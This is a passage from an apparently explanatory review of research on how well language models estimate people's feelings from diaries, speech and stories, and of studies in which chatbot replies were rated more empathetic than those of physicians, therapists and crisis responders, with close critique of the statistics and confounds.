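Tak and Gratch suggest that when nothing is known about the individual, an average observer's judgement may be a more useful standard for many applications. That is reasonable for a program that writes fiction, which has to predict how readers will expect a character to feel. They also say that a model used for therapy needs to match what the individual actually feels. Ana wouldn't benefit from a reply that helped her cope with a fear she didn't have, even if most people in her position would have been afraid.

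A single report also can't show whether a model was wrong because it missed something lasting about the person or because the person gave a rating that they would change the next day. Researchers would need repeated reports from the same person to tell.

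## Following one person over time and telling people apart

In a diary study, people rate their mood each day and write or talk about what happened. The between-person correlation between a model's mood estimates and these ratings shows whether the model can distinguish people who generally feel better from those who generally feel worse. The within-person correlation shows whether it can detect when someone feels better or worse than usual.

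Suppose two people rate their mood out of ten on three days, and a model predicts each rating from what they wrote.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A's report | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Prediction for person A | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Person B's report | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Prediction for person B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Across all six reports, the correlation between reports and predictions is 0.86. Within each person it is −1, because the model rates each person's best day as their worst and vice versa.

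Both the reports and the predictions average 5. Multiplying each report's distance from 5 by the matching prediction's distance from 5 and adding up the results gives 50. The difference between the two people contributes 54 to this total, and the day-to-day changes within each person contribute −4. The squared distances add up to 58 for the reports and 58 for the predictions, so the correlation is 50 ÷ 58, or 0.86. A model that ignored the diaries and predicted 8 for A and 2 for B every day would get an even higher correlation of √(54 ÷ 58), or 0.96.

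If a model always predicts each person's average mood, its overall correlation with the actual ratings equals the square root of the share of variance that lies between people. *Systematic Evaluation of Auto-Encoding and Large Language Model Representations* (Singh, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2025) measured this share in about 10,000 short texts by 120 US service-industry workers, who described and rated their feelings up to three times a day. It was 30% for valence and 11% for arousal, so predicting each worker's average would give correlations of about 0.54 and 0.33. Many reported correlations for daily feelings are no higher, so a single correlation across everyone's ratings is weak evidence that a model can follow a person's mood.

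### Prompted models and trained predictors

Some studies prompt a language model to read a diary entry and give a rating. Others use the model only to turn the entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and then train a separate predictor to estimate people's ratings from it. As with linear probes for beliefs, a predictor's success shows that the text contains information about how the writer felt, but a chatbot given the same text may not use that information.

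Singh and colleagues compared trained predictors with a prompted language model. For measures that change quickly, such as mood and craving for alcohol, the best trained predictors had an average correlation of 0.39 with people's reports. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, reached 0.28 when prompted without examples and 0.35 with a few examples. For stable traits such as personality, the model prompted with examples had the highest correlation, 0.48, compared with 0.44 for the best trained predictor, but its squared error was about a third larger. It ranked people in roughly the right order but was worse at matching the numbers they gave, which a trained predictor learns to do from its training data.

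Koch, Harari and colleagues, in *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*, trained predictors on 12,285 short phone recordings by 934 people, about 13 each, and tested them on people left out of the training data. Their predictions had rank correlations with what people reported feeling at the time of 0.37 for contentment, 0.35 for arousal and 0.24 for sadness. The predictors could use both tone of voice and words, but words were the most predictive.

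Testing on new people matters because a predictor can learn to recognise someone's way of writing or speaking and then predict that person's usual mood. Shah, Shah and Aryal (2026), in *AI4PC-Howard University at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, kept the people in their training and test data separate for this reason. But this precaution doesn't separate the two kinds of agreement, because a predictor can still detect that a stranger sounds like a contented person without detecting which of their days are better.

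### Depression and happiness in diaries

*Large language models for depression assessment from brief daily diaries* analyzes video diaries that 108 people recorded for 14 to 21 days between 2016 and 2018. The participants also rated their depression each day, and language models later scored it from the transcripts. Within each person, the models' scores correlated with the daily ratings at 0.45 (95% confidence interval, 0.40 to 0.49). When the researchers averaged each person's scores across days, the correlation between people was 0.61 (0.43 to 0.75).

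The models could therefore tell people's worse days from their better ones to some extent, and not only who was more depressed. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about 20% of the day-to-day variation in people's ratings. The higher correlation of 0.61 for people's averages doesn't show that the models were better at telling people apart than days, because averaging removes much of the noise in a single day's rating, and the confidence interval for the averages includes 0.45. The researchers deliberately recruited people with a wide range of mental health problems, and 45% were in outpatient treatment. Large differences between people are easier to detect, so the 0.61 would probably be lower in a group of mostly healthy people.

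Some of the disagreement may not be due to errors by the models. Their averaged scores also correlated at 0.53 with the severity of depression found in a clinical interview, and they helped predict the interview result even after the researchers accounted for people's own ratings. The diaries seem to have contained information about depression that the daily questionnaires missed.

*Estimating Longitudinal Changes in Workday Happiness From Daily Report Texts Among Employees* (Hayashi, Ito and colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate correlation for each person. Eleven employees of a Japanese electronics manufacturer wrote about three lines at the end of each workday, for up to six months, and rated how happy they had been from 0 to 10. The researchers prompted a Japanese version of Llama 3.1 8B to estimate the rating from the text, without giving it any examples. They also used 1,725 reports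 from another company to train a predictor based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model.

One employee answered 8 every day, so those answers had no variation to correlate with. For the other ten, Llama's correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.81, with a median of 0.64, and the BERT predictor's ranged from −0.06 to 0.65, with a median of 0.57. Both methods failed on the same person, who often used the phrase "A nice day that..." in the reports.

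A high correlation within one person doesn't always mean that the model follows daily changes, either. Another employee began to report 0 repeatedly after April 2023, and the entries became very similar. Llama's correlation of 0.72 for this person may be due in large part to that one lasting change.

Both models, however, had larger errors than someone would have had by guessing each employee's average every day. Averaged over the 11 employees, the root mean square error was 2.07 points for Llama and 1.87 for the BERT predictor. Guessing the average would have given an error of about 1.46, which is the average of the employees' standard deviations. But it would never have identified a bad day, while the models often did. If researchers adjusted a model's estimates to each person's own average and spread, a correlation of 0.64 would reduce the error to 77% of the error from guessing the average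 (√(1 − 0.64²) ≈ 0.77).

Arousal is often harder to read from text than valence. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) tested a companion chatbot that estimated users' feelings from what they told it about their day. Its estimates correlated with the users' ratings at 0.67 for valence and 0.54 for dominance (how much in control they felt), but only 0.24 for arousal. If these figures pool everyone's entries, as such figures usually do, some of the agreement may come from differences between users. The chatbot misjudged how strong a feeling was more often than whether it was good or bad. One user said its interpretation became less flat only after they wrote "I'm very sad."

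### SemEval-2026 Task 2

SemEval is a yearly series of competitions in which research teams test their systems on the same language data. Nikita Soni and colleagues organised Task 2 in 2026, using texts in which US service-industry workers answered the question "How are you feeling?" Some wrote short essays and others listed words. Each person also chose a point on a grid, which gave a valence score from 0 to 4 and an arousal score from 0 to 2. The training data contained 2,764 texts by 137 people.

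Twenty-five teams tried to estimate these ratings from the texts. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came first overall, with the best result for arousal and the sixth best for valence. The system prompted GPT-5 with example texts and ratings. The table compares its correlations on the test data with those of the same team's statistical model and the organisers' baseline.

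| System | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted with examples | 0.667 | 0.554 |
| Statistical model of emotion words and ratings | 0.589 | 0.327 |
| Baseline trained on BERT embeddings | 0.557 | 0.299 |

Smaller trained models also did well. Tee (2026), in *Khaleesiyali at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, combined RoBERTa with a dictionary that rates words for emotion and reached an average correlation of 0.547, closer to the average of GPT-5's two scores (0.61) than to the baseline's (0.43).

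The organisers avoided the trap in the example of persons A and B by calculating the between-person and within-person correlations separately. They then combined the two into the single score in the table, using Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)).

If the combined score is a simple average of the two z values, converted back into a correlation, then GPT-5's 0.667 for valence could come from 0.667 both between people and within them, or from 0.80 between people and only 0.47 within them. Hryhoryeva and colleagues give only the combined figure, so their result doesn't show how well GPT-5 followed individuals.

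#### People the system had seen before

Some people in the test data also appeared in the training data. For them, Hryhoryeva and colleagues could show GPT-5 the person's own earlier texts and ratings, while for new people they used examples from others. They report that the strong result for arousal came largely from the people who were also in the training data.

Their development data allow a closer comparison, using OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B with 15 examples. The person's own texts raised the correlation only from 0.629 to 0.647 for valence and from 0.351 to 0.370 for arousal, but they reduced the average error for valence from 0.685 to 0.590. So a person's history seems to have helped the model mainly to match how that person uses the scale, and less to tell when their mood rose or fell.

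One user, for example, wrote "Happy, Excited, Motivation, Energy, Mindful" and chose the point on the grid for "active", which has a neutral valence of 2. The model predicted 4, the most pleasant rating, without the user's history and 2 with it. But the user had given the same rating to the other texts in the example, so the model could have got this right by repeating the user's usual answer, without learning anything about that day.

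#### Forecasting the next change

In another part of the competition, 14 teams predicted how much someone's valence and arousal would change from one entry to the next. Hryhoryeva and colleagues won this part too, with a small neural network that didn't read the texts. It used recent ratings, the latest change and a few numbers it had learned about each person.

| System | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
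| Winning system, without text | 0.675 | 0.683 |
| Baseline using only the current rating | 0.615 | 0.670 |
| Baseline using the current rating and text | 0.430 | 0.405 |

These correlations look high for forecasts of the future, but a very simple rule can produce them. Someone who reports an unusually good mood today will probably report a worse one next time, because unusual ratings tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose people's ratings vary at random around a fixed average, with variance σ². The change from one rating to the next then has variance 2σ², and its covariance with the current rating is −σ². The correlation between the current rating and the coming change is

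−σ² ÷ (σ × √2 σ) = −1 ÷ √2, or about −0.71.

So a system that always predicts a return towards the average would score 0.71 even if nothing about the next day were predictable. The winning scores are no better. They may still reflect some skill, because moods carry over from day to day, which lowers the score this simple rule can achieve.

With only 46 forecasts in the test, the 95% confidence interval for the winning system's score of 0.675 runs from about 0.48 to 0.81, which includes the baseline's 0.615. Prompted models did no better than the current rating alone. On the development data, the best prompt for GPT-OSS scored 0.469 for valence and 0.607 for arousal, while the current rating scored 0.520 and 0.609.

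Text may be more useful for predicting slower changes. In *UAlberta at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, Ho, Bui and colleagues (2026) used text embeddings and a neural network that processes a sequence step by step to forecast changes in people's general disposition, and came first. For changes from one entry to the next, they relied on time-series forecasting and came third.

### Different reactions to the same event

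A model can often tell two diary writers apart by what happened to them, because their days differ. When two people react to the same event, the model can tell them apart only by using information about the people themselves. In CAREBench, small open models were poor even at predicting which parts of a story observers would disagree about.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-E²*, tested whether a personality profile helps. They asked 36 people to read 3,111 news reports, social media posts and personal stories and choose how each one would make them feel: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral. The participants also filled in two personality questionnaires, one for the Big Five traits (such as extraversion and neuroticism) and one for the Myers–Briggs types.

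For their main test of language models, the researchers selected events on which people with similar personalities tended to agree. The table gives the percentage of GPT-5.1's answers that were right. Guessing would give about 14% for the first choice and 29% for the first two.

| What GPT-5.1 received | First choice correct | Correct answer among first two choices |
|---|---|---|
| The event | 29 | 49 |
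| The event and a Big Five profile | 27 | 56 |
| The event, the profile and an instruction to reason step by step | 31 | 55 |

The profile made almost no difference to the first choice. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 100 events, so a difference of two points would be two events, and even the rise from 49% to 56% could be due to chance. Among the smaller models, Qwen3 8B improved from 20% to 28% with the profile, but Llama 3 8B and Ministral 3 8B got slightly worse.

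The profile had a much larger effect on how convincing the explanations were. Five reviewers compared explanations that the models wrote with a Big Five profile, with a Myers–Briggs type or with neither. They preferred GPT-5.1's Big Five version 79% of the time for consistency with the person's profile and 70% of the time for plausibility. The consistency result is hardly surprising, since the other versions were written without the Big Five scores. The plausibility result is more worrying, because a reader who saw only the explanations would think GPT-5.1 had learned a good deal about the person from the profile, when its first choice was right about as often without it. Yang and colleagues conclude that personality information significantly improves the models' comprehension, but their accuracy figures give this little support.

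It is also unclear how much personality affected the participants' reactions. Yang and colleagues report that people agreed more within personality groups than across them, by 26 percentage points for a group of three people and by 8 points for a group of eleven. Part of this gap may come from the scoring. If the researchers compared each person with the most common answer in the group, each member of a small group strongly influenced the answer they were scored against. That would produce the largest gap in the smallest groups, even if personality made no difference. All the participants were also university-educated and between 18 and 25, so the study provides little evidence about differences across a wider population.

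#### Profiles based on age, gender and culture

*Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Karnaze and colleagues, 2025) tested how a person's demographic profile affects the emotion that models attribute to them. The researchers took 300 of people's written accounts of their own emotional experiences, hid the emotion words where necessary, and asked Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to name the emotion. They presented each account with different descriptions of its author, using 315 combinations of age, gender and culture, some of which left out one or more of these. Since the account stayed the same, differences between the answers showed the influence of the profile.

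Adding a profile tended to make the models predict weaker emotions, especially for people described as coming from a Confucian culture. The models predicted more anger for people described as gender-queer. Profiles also affected the models' replies. In one example, the reply to a man from an English-speaking culture focused on solving the problem, while the reply to a woman from a Confucian culture referred more to her cultural background. Malik and colleagues say the shifts broadly match research on these groups, with exceptions that include people from Confucian cultures.

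Many of the average shifts were tiny. Describing the author as female raised Llama's predicted anger by 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the profile contained nothing else, and lowered it by 0.006 when the profile could also include age and culture. Shifts this small may reverse by chance, though an average near zero can also result from larger changes in opposite directions on individual accounts.

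These results show that a profile can bring stereotypes into a model's answers, but not whether a true profile makes the answers more accurate. Each account had one real author, so most of the profiles attached to it were false. A direct test would compare predictions made with the author's true profile, a false one and none. The models had plenty of room to improve, since they named the author's exact emotion only 12% to 18% of the time when they could answer with any word.

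Even an accurate generalisation about a group usually helps little in predicting what an individual feels. Suppose women's average anger after some event is 0.2 standard deviations higher than men's. In a group with equal numbers of both, gender would explain only about 1% of the variation in anger, because people of the same gender differ so much. A model that noticeably changed its prediction on learning someone's gender would be giving gender too much weight.

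### Personal history and its cost in privacy

A person's own past ratings are more useful than a profile, at least for learning how that person uses a scale, but they have to be real ratings. When Hryhoryeva and colleagues gradually replaced the person's earlier ratings in the prompt with the model's predictions, the correlation for valence fell slightly, from 0.647 to 0.637, perhaps because the model's errors accumulated. A system that follows someone for months would therefore need them to keep reporting how they feel, which takes effort. Several of the employees in Hayashi and colleagues' study stopped writing before it ended.

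Knowing why an event matters to someone also helps. Hayashi and colleagues cite the entry "Today I have a meeting!!!", which could be good news for one employee and bad news for another. A model can't tell which without knowing something about the writer's values and circumstances. In CAREBench, people's own explanations of how they had seen an event made the models' appraisals slightly more accurate.

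People also have the most reason to keep this information private. A few months of diary entries can reveal illnesses, conflicts with colleagues and details about family members who never agreed to take part. Hryhoryeva and colleagues warn about the privacy risks of sending such texts to a proprietary model like GPT-5. Hayashi and colleagues chose a version of Llama that a company can run on its own computers, and its median correlation of 0.64 suggests that following someone's mood doesn't require a large model on someone else's server. They also told employees to leave out personal information, which protects privacy but may remove the details that explain a bad day.

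Running the model locally doesn't protect employees from their employer. Hayashi and colleagues advise companies not to use the estimates to evaluate staff, because this could damage trust and discourage people from writing honestly. It would also make the estimates worse, since an employee who expects a manager to see the score has a reason to write about "a nice day" whatever happened, and a model that reads only the diary couldn't detect this.

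## Chatbot replies rated more empathetic than clinicians' replies

A chatbot's reply can seem empathetic even if it misjudges the person's feelings, just as Ben's reply seemed kind to Ana. In a typical study, people read a message and two replies, one from a person and one from a language model, and rate how empathetic each reply is. Chatbots usually score higher, even against doctors and therapists.

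### ChatGPT and physicians on Reddit

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) used 195 randomly chosen questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions from the public. Moderators check the credentials of health professionals who reply, and a physician had answered each question in the sample. In December 2022 the researchers entered each question into a new session of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

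Five health professionals rated the replies, with three of them judging each pair. They didn't know which reply came from the chatbot, and the researchers had removed phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". The raters chose the better reply, then scored both from 1 to 5 for the quality of the information and for "the empathy or bedside manner provided".

| | Physicians | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
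| Average empathy score | 2.15 | 3.65 |
| Empathetic or very empathetic replies | 4.6% | 45.1% |
| Average quality score | 3.26 | 4.13 |
| Replies of good or very good quality | 22.1% | 78.5% |
| Average length in words | 52 | 211 |

The raters preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of 585 judgements. One question came from someone who had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The physician wrote "Sounds like you will be fine", advised flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear about the accident, then explained at length how to rinse the eye and when to seek help. The physician's reply scored 2.33 for empathy and ChatGPT's scored 4.67.

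More than half of ChatGPT's replies were rated below "empathetic". The gap between ChatGPT's 45.1% and the physicians' 4.6% is large partly because about 80% of the physicians' replies scored below the middle of the scale.

All five raters were co-authors, which Ayers and colleagues acknowledge could have biased the scores. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison with a large sample of online participants, who also found the chatbot's replies more empathetic, so the result doesn't depend on those five people. But Ayers and colleagues didn't ask the patients who posted the questions what they thought of the replies.

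### Pooling the clinical studies

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that used material from real patients to compare chatbots with health professionals. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy. In the other two, both about dermatology, the dermatologists did better.

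The studies used different scales, so the researchers combined them using the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of the scores. The pooled difference was 0.87 in the chatbots' favour (95% confidence interval, 0.54 to 1.20). Howcroft and colleagues equate this to a 73% chance that a chatbot's reply will seem more empathetic than a professional's.

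The pooled estimate also comes from 13 studies, but the two sets differ. The estimate leaves out Chen and colleagues' oncology study, which favoured chatbots, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had answered the same questions and the review analysed the two models separately. It also leaves out Li and colleagues' dermatology study, which lacked the necessary figures. It includes the other dermatology study, by Reynolds and colleagues, although one sentence in the review says the researchers excluded it.

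The results varied greatly, from −0.99 in Reynolds and colleagues' study to 2.08 in a study of replies to patients' complaints. By the review's calculations, 97% of the variation reflects differences between the studies rather than chance. The nine studies of GPT-4 averaged 1.03, with a between-study variance of 0.19. The standard error of that average is about 0.16, so the result of another study like these should fall within

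1.03 ± 2.31 × √(0.19 + 0.16²),

or between about 0 and 2.1. A confident statement that GPT-4 beats clinicians by one standard deviation would therefore be misleading about any particular setting.

Some of this variation may come from the way studies score replies. The review lists Ayers and colleagues' result as a standardised difference of 1.91, which is their difference of 1.50 points divided by a spread of about 0.79. They had averaged three raters' scores, which reduces the spread and so makes the standardised difference larger. Maida and colleagues had 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis score answers to common questions about the disease. ChatGPT led by 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50, a standardised difference of 0.15. This was the only study in the review to use a validated empathy questionnaire.

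Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias moderate in nine studies and serious in six. Seven studies used a curated selection of patients' questions, and four took their questions from Reddit. In two studies, a human expert checked the chatbot's replies and blocked unsafe ones, so those scores don't show how the chatbot would have done alone.

### Two other meta-analyses

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), a review in the Journal of Medical Internet Research (JMIR), covers ten studies, six of which Howcroft and colleagues also included. It pools four of the ten and reports a standardised mean difference of 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60).

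That figure is hard to reconcile with the other review. Howcroft and colleagues give 1.44, 0.15 and 0.80 for three of the same studies. The fourth, by Yan and colleagues, found almost no difference in empathy scores (3.98 for ChatGPT and 3.95 for gastroenterologists), so the unweighted average of the four is about 0.6. The JMIR researchers had to estimate some missing measures of spread, which may explain the discrepancy. They also didn't preregister the review or use a formal tool to assess bias, so Howcroft and colleagues' estimate is the better one to rely on.

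*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review by Desmond Ong and colleagues, looks beyond medicine. It draws on *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, which estimated an advantage for AI of 0.54 standard deviations from 19 effect sizes, according to *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026). If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a chatbot's reply has about a 65% chance of being rated more empathetic than a human's, compared with 73% in the clinical studies.

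*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* also reports a new comparison, using 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 had an advantage of between 0.37 and 0.45 over people with a background in psychology. Chatbots may have a larger lead over clinicians because clinicians' replies are often short and practical, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

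### Therapists who knew about the contest

Unlike the physicians on Reddit, the 13 experts in *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) knew that researchers would compare their replies with a chatbot's. Most were psychologists, and they had a month to write their replies. The researchers wrote 18 descriptions of situations in couple therapy, and each expert answered nine. Each half of the group then voted for the best replies from the other half. The researchers also chose the best of several GPT-4 replies to each description.

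For each situation, 830 people in the United States saw either the therapist's reply or GPT-4's. They rated the reply from 1 to 7 on five statements, including one about whether it was caring and understanding, for a total between 5 and 35. GPT-4's replies averaged 27.72 and the therapists' averaged 26.12.

Hatch and colleagues call the 1.6-point difference large and give a standardised value of 1.63. But 1.6 points across five statements is only about a third of a point on each seven-point scale. A standardised value of 1.63 also implies that the ratings had a spread of about one point, which is implausibly small for individual people's totals. The researchers' own model predicts a spread of about three points, which would make the standardised difference about 0.5. GPT-4 did only slightly better than therapists who were trying to win.

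GPT-4 also had a prompt that defined five qualities of good therapy, closely matching those the participants would rate, and instructed it to optimise them. The result may therefore not apply to a chatbot without such instructions.

After rating each reply, participants guessed who had written it. They correctly identified 56% of the therapists' replies and 51% of GPT-4's. Ratings averaged 29.46 for replies they attributed to a therapist and 23.78 for those they attributed to ChatGPT. This difference is more than three times as large as the difference between replies actually written by therapists and by GPT-4. Hatch and colleagues suggest that people may be prejudiced against a machine acting as a therapist. But because participants rated the replies before guessing, some may have guessed "ChatGPT" because they disliked the reply.

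### Crisis responders and labelled replies

Researchers can separate these explanations by telling only some raters who wrote each reply and comparing the two groups' ratings. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, did this in two of four experiments, with 556 participants in total. Participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person.

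In the first two experiments, the human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten online volunteers, as judged by graduate students and research assistants. In the other two, they came from five crisis responders, volunteers trained to support distressed callers. The table shows GPT-4's lead in compassion ratings on a five-point scale.

| Experiment | Human writers | Authors hidden | Authors named |
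|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected volunteers | 0.58 | Not tested |
| 2 | Selected volunteers | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 3 | Crisis responders | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 4 | Crisis responders | Not tested | 0.50 |

Telling participants who wrote each reply cut GPT-4's lead by more than half in both experiments that tested this, so knowing that a machine wrote a reply makes it seem less compassionate. But GPT-4 still led. In the third experiment, participants chose its reply as better 74% of the time when they didn't know who wrote the replies and 62% when they did.

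The crisis responders scored no higher than the selected volunteers. This may be weak evidence about their skill, since they were trained to hold conversations with callers and the study asked them for a single written reply. The study also included only five responders, and another five might have scored higher or lower.

### Objections to the comparison

Critics can object that the clinicians were short of time, that chatbots write longer replies, that text leaves out voice and gesture, that the raters weren't the people receiving the replies, and that one reply isn't a conversation. Some of the studies above deal with one or two of these objections, but none deals with all of them. The studies in the table by Soroudi, Wan, Armbruster and Maida, each with colleagues, are among Howcroft and colleagues' 15 studies, and Yan and colleagues' study is in the JMIR review.

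| Objection | Study | What the researchers did | The chatbot's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | Hatch | Gave therapists a month | Remained |
| Lack of time | Ovsyannikova | Had crisis responders write for the study | Remained |
| Reply length | Ayers | Looked separately at physicians' longer replies | Shrank |
| Reply length | Soroudi | Tested brief ChatGPT replies | No longer significant |
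| Reply length | Hatch | Adjusted a computer's empathy scores for length and word types | No longer reliable |
| Text only | Wan | Gave patients spoken replies, but had raters read transcripts | Remained |
| Raters aren't recipients | Armbruster, Maida | Had patients rate answers to questions they hadn't asked | Remained |
| No follow-up | Yan | Included excerpts from longer exchanges | Reversed |

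#### Time and length

Physicians who volunteer answers to strangers on Reddit have little reason to spend ten minutes on a sympathetic paragraph, so Ayers and colleagues' study doesn't show how empathetic physicians can be. The therapists and crisis responders had a better chance to show empathy. When raters weren't told who wrote each reply, the chatbot's lead was 38% of the scale's full range against the physicians on Reddit, 21% against the crisis responders and 5% against the therapists, who had a month to write. The raters and questions also differed, but these figures fit the idea that lack of time explains much of the lead.

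The objection matters less if the question is what replies patients would actually receive. Clinicians are short of time, so patients who write to a busy clinic will get only what its staff have time to write.

Length is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at physicians' replies of above-median length, raters preferred ChatGPT's reply 71.4% of the time, and 62.0% of the time for the longest quarter. Physicians' longer replies also scored higher for empathy, though still below ChatGPT's. But the longest quarter began at only 62 words, while three quarters of ChatGPT's replies had at least 168, so even this analysis mostly compared short replies with long ones.

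Chatbots also wrote longer replies than clinicians in studies outside Reddit. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, the median reply was 77 words for physicians and 186 for the chatbot. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, therapists averaged about 390 words and chatbots more than 1,400.

Soroudi and colleagues tested length more directly by having ChatGPT write both brief and full replies to questions about plastic surgery. The full replies scored significantly higher for empathy than those from surgeons and other staff, but the brief ones didn't. The study was small, so it may have failed to detect an advantage for the brief replies.

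In Hatch and colleagues' study, GPT-4's replies were about twice as long as the therapists'. The researchers had a language model score all 36 replies for empathy, and GPT-4's standardised lead fell from 0.75 to 0.25 after they adjusted for length and for the numbers of nouns, verbs and other word types. With so few replies, the 95% interval ran from −0.73 to 1.18, so the adjusted result is compatible with no lead or a large one. They didn't adjust the scores from the 830 participants this way. Ovsyannikova and colleagues didn't adjust for length in their main analyses either.

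It also isn't clear that researchers should adjust for length. Acknowledging that someone is frightened takes words, and the physician's reply about the bleach seemed cold partly because it said so little. An adjusted score helps explain the chatbots' lead by showing whether replies of equal length would seem equally empathetic, while the unadjusted score shows how the replies compare as written. Researchers could separate length from content by asking clinicians for 200 words and chatbots for 50, then comparing these replies with ones of the usual length.

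#### Speech and follow-up

Comparing written replies puts doctors at a disadvantage that a text chatbot doesn't share, because text leaves out their tone of voice, facial expressions and gestures. Howcroft and colleagues accept this objection but reply that clinicians increasingly write to their patients, so the results apply to those messages.

A randomised trial by Wan and colleagues at a hospital's outpatient reception came closest to comparing spoken replies. Software transcribed what patients said, GPT-3.5 composed a reply under human supervision, and a computer read it aloud. The system scored higher for empathy than reception nurses, by a standardised difference of 0.79. But the raters read transcripts, so a warm tone of voice couldn't have raised the nurses' scores.

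A single reply also leaves no chance to correct a misunderstanding. Yan and colleagues' study of questions about inflammatory bowel disease included some excerpts from longer exchanges between patients and physicians. Raters found ChatGPT less empathetic than the physicians on these excerpts, and worse overall. The JMIR review nevertheless says that AI replies were at worst equivalent to human ones, which contradicts its own account of this study. Yan and colleagues used GPT-3.5, so newer models may handle such exchanges better.

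Physicians on a forum also know nothing about the person beyond the post. Clinicians replied to their own patients, with access to their records, in only two of Howcroft and colleagues' 15 studies. In one, GPT-4 drafted replies to messages on a patient portal, and the chatbot led by 0.48. In the other, Reynolds and colleagues' dermatology study, the clinicians led by 0.99. Two studies can't show that knowing the patient closes the gap, but neither produced one of the large chatbot leads that raise the pooled estimate.

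#### Who rated the replies

None of the raters in Howcroft and colleagues' 15 studies had asked the questions, but some were patients, and they also tended to favour the chatbot. Armbruster and colleagues had 64 patients rate answers to questions from a German website, and GPT-4's answers averaged 4.18 for empathy, compared with 2.70 for the physicians' answers. The patients couldn't tell which answers physicians had judged potentially harmful, and rated even those highly.

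Patients and professionals don't always agree, though. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with rheumatologists' answers to questions about lupus, an autoimmune disease. In Chinese, the rheumatologists rating the answers found GPT-4 significantly more empathetic, but patients didn't. In English, the result was reversed. Doctors' ratings are therefore a poor substitute for patients' ratings, and even a panel of patients may judge an answer differently from the person who asked the question.

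Raters may also be able to tell who wrote a reply without being told. Hatch and colleagues' participants could barely tell, but evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* recognised at least 69 of the chatbot's 70 replies. If raters mark down replies they think a machine wrote, as people did in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot's lead would look smaller than it is. Raters who hope the chatbot will do well could make its lead look larger.

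### Newer models on the same kind of question

Most of these results come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, on health questions from Reddit. Evaluators gave physicians' replies a larger share of negative ratings than the models' replies on nine of ten qualities, including empathy. The exception was the use of references.

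Raters agreed that Gemini's replies were empathetic in more than 90% of ratings. GPT-5's share was significantly lower, so a newer model doesn't necessarily seem more empathetic than its rivals. Because the study again compares chatbots with physicians on Reddit, the objections about time, speech and follow-up still apply.

### What the raters were judging

An empathy score partly reflects how much the rater liked the reply as a whole. The five statements in Hatch and colleagues' study covered different qualities, such as caring and relevance to people from different cultures, but participants who found a reply caring usually approved of it in other ways too. Ratings were so consistent across the statements that the average correlation between any two statements must have been about 0.76.

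Raters can distinguish empathy from usefulness. In a study by He and colleagues, evaluators rated ChatGPT's answers to questions about autism as more empathetic than physicians' answers but less useful. They preferred the physicians' answers 47% of the time and ChatGPT's 35% of the time.

In their fourth experiment, Ovsyannikova and colleagues asked raters about caring and understanding separately. GPT-4's replies scored 0.55 points higher than the crisis responders' on caring but only 0.24 higher on understanding. Even the questions about understanding were about the reply's text, such as whether it paraphrased the experience or asked to hear more. A reply can do both and still be wrong about what the person felt. The people in the accounts were also hypothetical, so nobody could confirm whether a reply was right about their feelings.

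*Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (2024) states that it studies only how people perceive the replies, not whether AI can have empathy. Ratings of this kind measure how empathic a text seems to someone else.

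## Which features of the wording earn high empathy ratings

If chatbots score well because they have learned how an empathetic reply sounds, their replies to different people should share features. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, published in April 2026, looked for such features in the replies to the 101 Reddit posts on which models outscored people with a psychology background. The posts were about relationships, family, work or study, travel, or mental health.

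Twenty-seven people with at least a bachelor's degree in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies. The researchers told them to write as a close friend would and set no length. The researchers told GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 to write 100 to 150 words as a peer supporter. Another 500 people, who didn't know who had written each reply, rated the replies for empathy from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.71 for the human replies, 4.18 for GPT-4 Turbo's, 4.14 for Llama's and 4.20 for Qwen's.

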